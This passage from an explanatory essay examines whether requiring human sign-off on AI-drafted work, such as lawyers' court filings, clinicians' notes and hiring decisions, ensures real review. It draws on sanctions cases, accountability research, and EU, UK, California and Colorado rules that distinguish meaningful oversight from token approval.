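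Charlotin's notes on the Billups case mention five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, although the attorneys had attended training. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's supreme court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented.

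Documented cases of a lawyer signing a separate AI certificate for a filing with false citations are hard to find. They may well exist, but the database doesn't record whether the judge required a certificate. So the evidence is mostly about the ordinary signature, and is little use for judging whether a second one helps.

### Why rising counts don't show that signing fails

These cases prove that a signature with real penalties behind it doesn't guarantee checking. They can't show that it has no effect, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound. Charlotin points out that his database doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. The number of cases that end up in it is roughly

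cases = AI-assisted filings × P(invented citation in draft) × P(signer misses it) × P(someone else notices)

Only the third factor on the right measures how well lawyers check. The table gives a hypothetical example in which lawyers check better but the count rises.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation (5%) | 10,000 | 30,000 |
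| Signer misses it | 1,000 (10%) | 1,500 (5%) |
| A judge or opponent notices | 200 (20%) | 360 (24%) |

The lawyers in this example halve the share of errors they miss, yet the number of known cases rises by 80 percent. The real increase from 2025 to 2026 could have happened this way, or because lawyers became more careless.

Better AI systems haven't reliably reduced the second factor. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that GPT-5.1 invented citations significantly more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has since released newer models, so this result may no longer describe what lawyers use. The UNC library also cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave hallucinated answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries.

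There is also no unsigned group to compare with. People who represent themselves have to sign their filings too, and they may have more entries only because more of them rely on a chatbot or because they can't easily look up cases.

Some judges require a certificate and others don't, which would allow a better test. Researchers could randomly sample filings from both groups of judges and check every citation with the kind of software that *Who Checks the Citations?* set out to evaluate. If 1 in 200 filings contained an invented citation when no certificate was required, and 1 in 400 when one was, they would need about 9,400 filings in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to compare each court with its own earlier record, because judges who have already had trouble with fake cases are probably more likely to require a certificate.

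### Does a signature mainly move the blame?

Some critics think the main effect of human sign-off is to decide who takes the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish published an influential account of what she called the "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in highly automated systems, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her examples was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although the design of the automation had helped put them in a situation they didn't understand.

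Ben Green made a similar argument about public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt and shift responsibility from the officials and vendors who chose the system to the employees who have to use it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

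A recent Delaware case shows that someone can take responsibility for a draft without scrutinizing it closely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors after the false citations had reached the court. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two.

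One reply to the critics is that removing the signature would make blame easier to escape. tianpan.co's *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), a practitioner's essay, describes a company whose staff had approved denials in bulk on an AI system's advice, leaving patients to appeal one by one. When patients sued, the company blamed the AI, which shifted blame away from people, including the executives who had approved the system. A named reviewer at least gives the patient someone to question, though someone else may deserve the questions more.

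Harvey Castro, a physician, makes a related case in *AI in clinical documentation* (2026). An AI system can't hold a license or testify in court, so he wants no AI-generated clinical recommendation to carry authority until a person has attested to it. But he concedes a good part of Green's argument when he writes that "clicking 'sign' is not the same as authorship" and asks for audit trails that show meaningful engagement as well as a name.

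Blaming the signer is fairer when she had a real chance to catch the error. The pilots Elish describes had minutes to make sense of a failing system. A lawyer can look up a case before filing, so holding her responsible for an invented one seems fair, and the prospect of blame may well make other lawyers check. A physician with 40 drafts and no time set aside to read them is more like the pilots. Making her sign for every draft might get her to check a few more, but it would mostly shift the blame for the hospital's staffing decisions to her.

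Courts can hold both the individual and the organization responsible. The judge in Billups sanctioned counsel and also ordered an audit of past filings, and American Bar Association guidance requires managers at law firms to set clear policies on AI. In the case that Brinsa describes, though, the judge fined only the lawyer, who had some influence over the firm's use of AI because he led its work on AI policy. The firm's policy and training evidently helped it avoid a penalty but were less effective at protecting the court.

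### How the law tells real review from nominal review

Lawmakers face a similar problem. Many rules apply only when a machine makes a decision about someone, so a company could try to avoid them by having an employee click "approve" on everything the machine decides. In several legal systems, whether the rules apply now depends on what the employee actually did.

The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In guidance first issued in 2017, European regulators said that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture." They said the reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A British law passed in 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

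*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) summarizes the three-part test in California's rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer doesn't meet all three requirements, the business has in effect let the system decide.

Colorado's rules are the most detailed. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that they cover technology used to "materially influence" decisions with serious consequences for people, in fields such as hiring, lending and housing. The state's attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, 2026. The adopted text, as quoted in Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), presumes that a score or recommendation influenced a decision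 if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding.

An employer can rebut that presumption, but only with evidence about the person who decided. Staney lists what counts:

- She independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority and the expertise to conduct her own review.
- The employer has made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

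In an example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because she saw the score while deciding, but she can probably rebut it if she can document her review. If she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she can't rebut it. Staney quotes one law firm's summary: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

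The presumption fits the experiments better than most laws on human review do. The oncologists in Boston gave different advice when they started from GPT-4's drafts, even though no one told them to follow the drafts, so it makes sense to assume that seeing an AI system's answer affects people's judgment. Colorado's rules on appeals are stricter. If a rejected applicant asks for a human review, the employer generally has 45 days to complete it, and AI "may not assist." An August draft also required the reviewer to be independent where feasible, trained on the system, and given real authority to override it, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

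The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require a notice of an unfavorable decision to tell the applicant what part the system and any human reviewer played. This is closer to what the students in the accountability experiment expected than a tick in a log is, because the employer would have to give an account after every unfavorable decision, not only after a scandal.

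Colorado's question about time may be the hardest for employers to answer. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, says of his industry, "We tracked how fast. We never tracked how." Recruiters whose managers measured only their speed were in the same position as the students who were held accountable for their response times, and that kind of accountability did not improve accuracy.

No employer has yet had to defend its reviews under these rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and employers get 60 days to fix a violation. A court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by xAI.

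Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stop the system or "disregard, override or reverse the output" (quoted in an international report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the presence of an override button will be evidence only that a person could have disagreed. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies themselves report that users who have become used to approval prompts approve actions without scrutiny.

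These tests all measure whether the reviewer was able to check the draft, and none measures how many errors she caught. The physicians in Biro's experiment would probably have passed most of the tests. They had the training and authority to change any draft, and they had the patient's message in front of them, yet 15 of 20 missed the child with signs of ketoacidosis.

Colorado's last kind of evidence, a decision that went against the system, comes closest to measuring results, but it has the same weakness as an approval rate. A recruiter who read nothing and occasionally overruled the system at random could show the attorney general as many disagreements as a careful recruiter.
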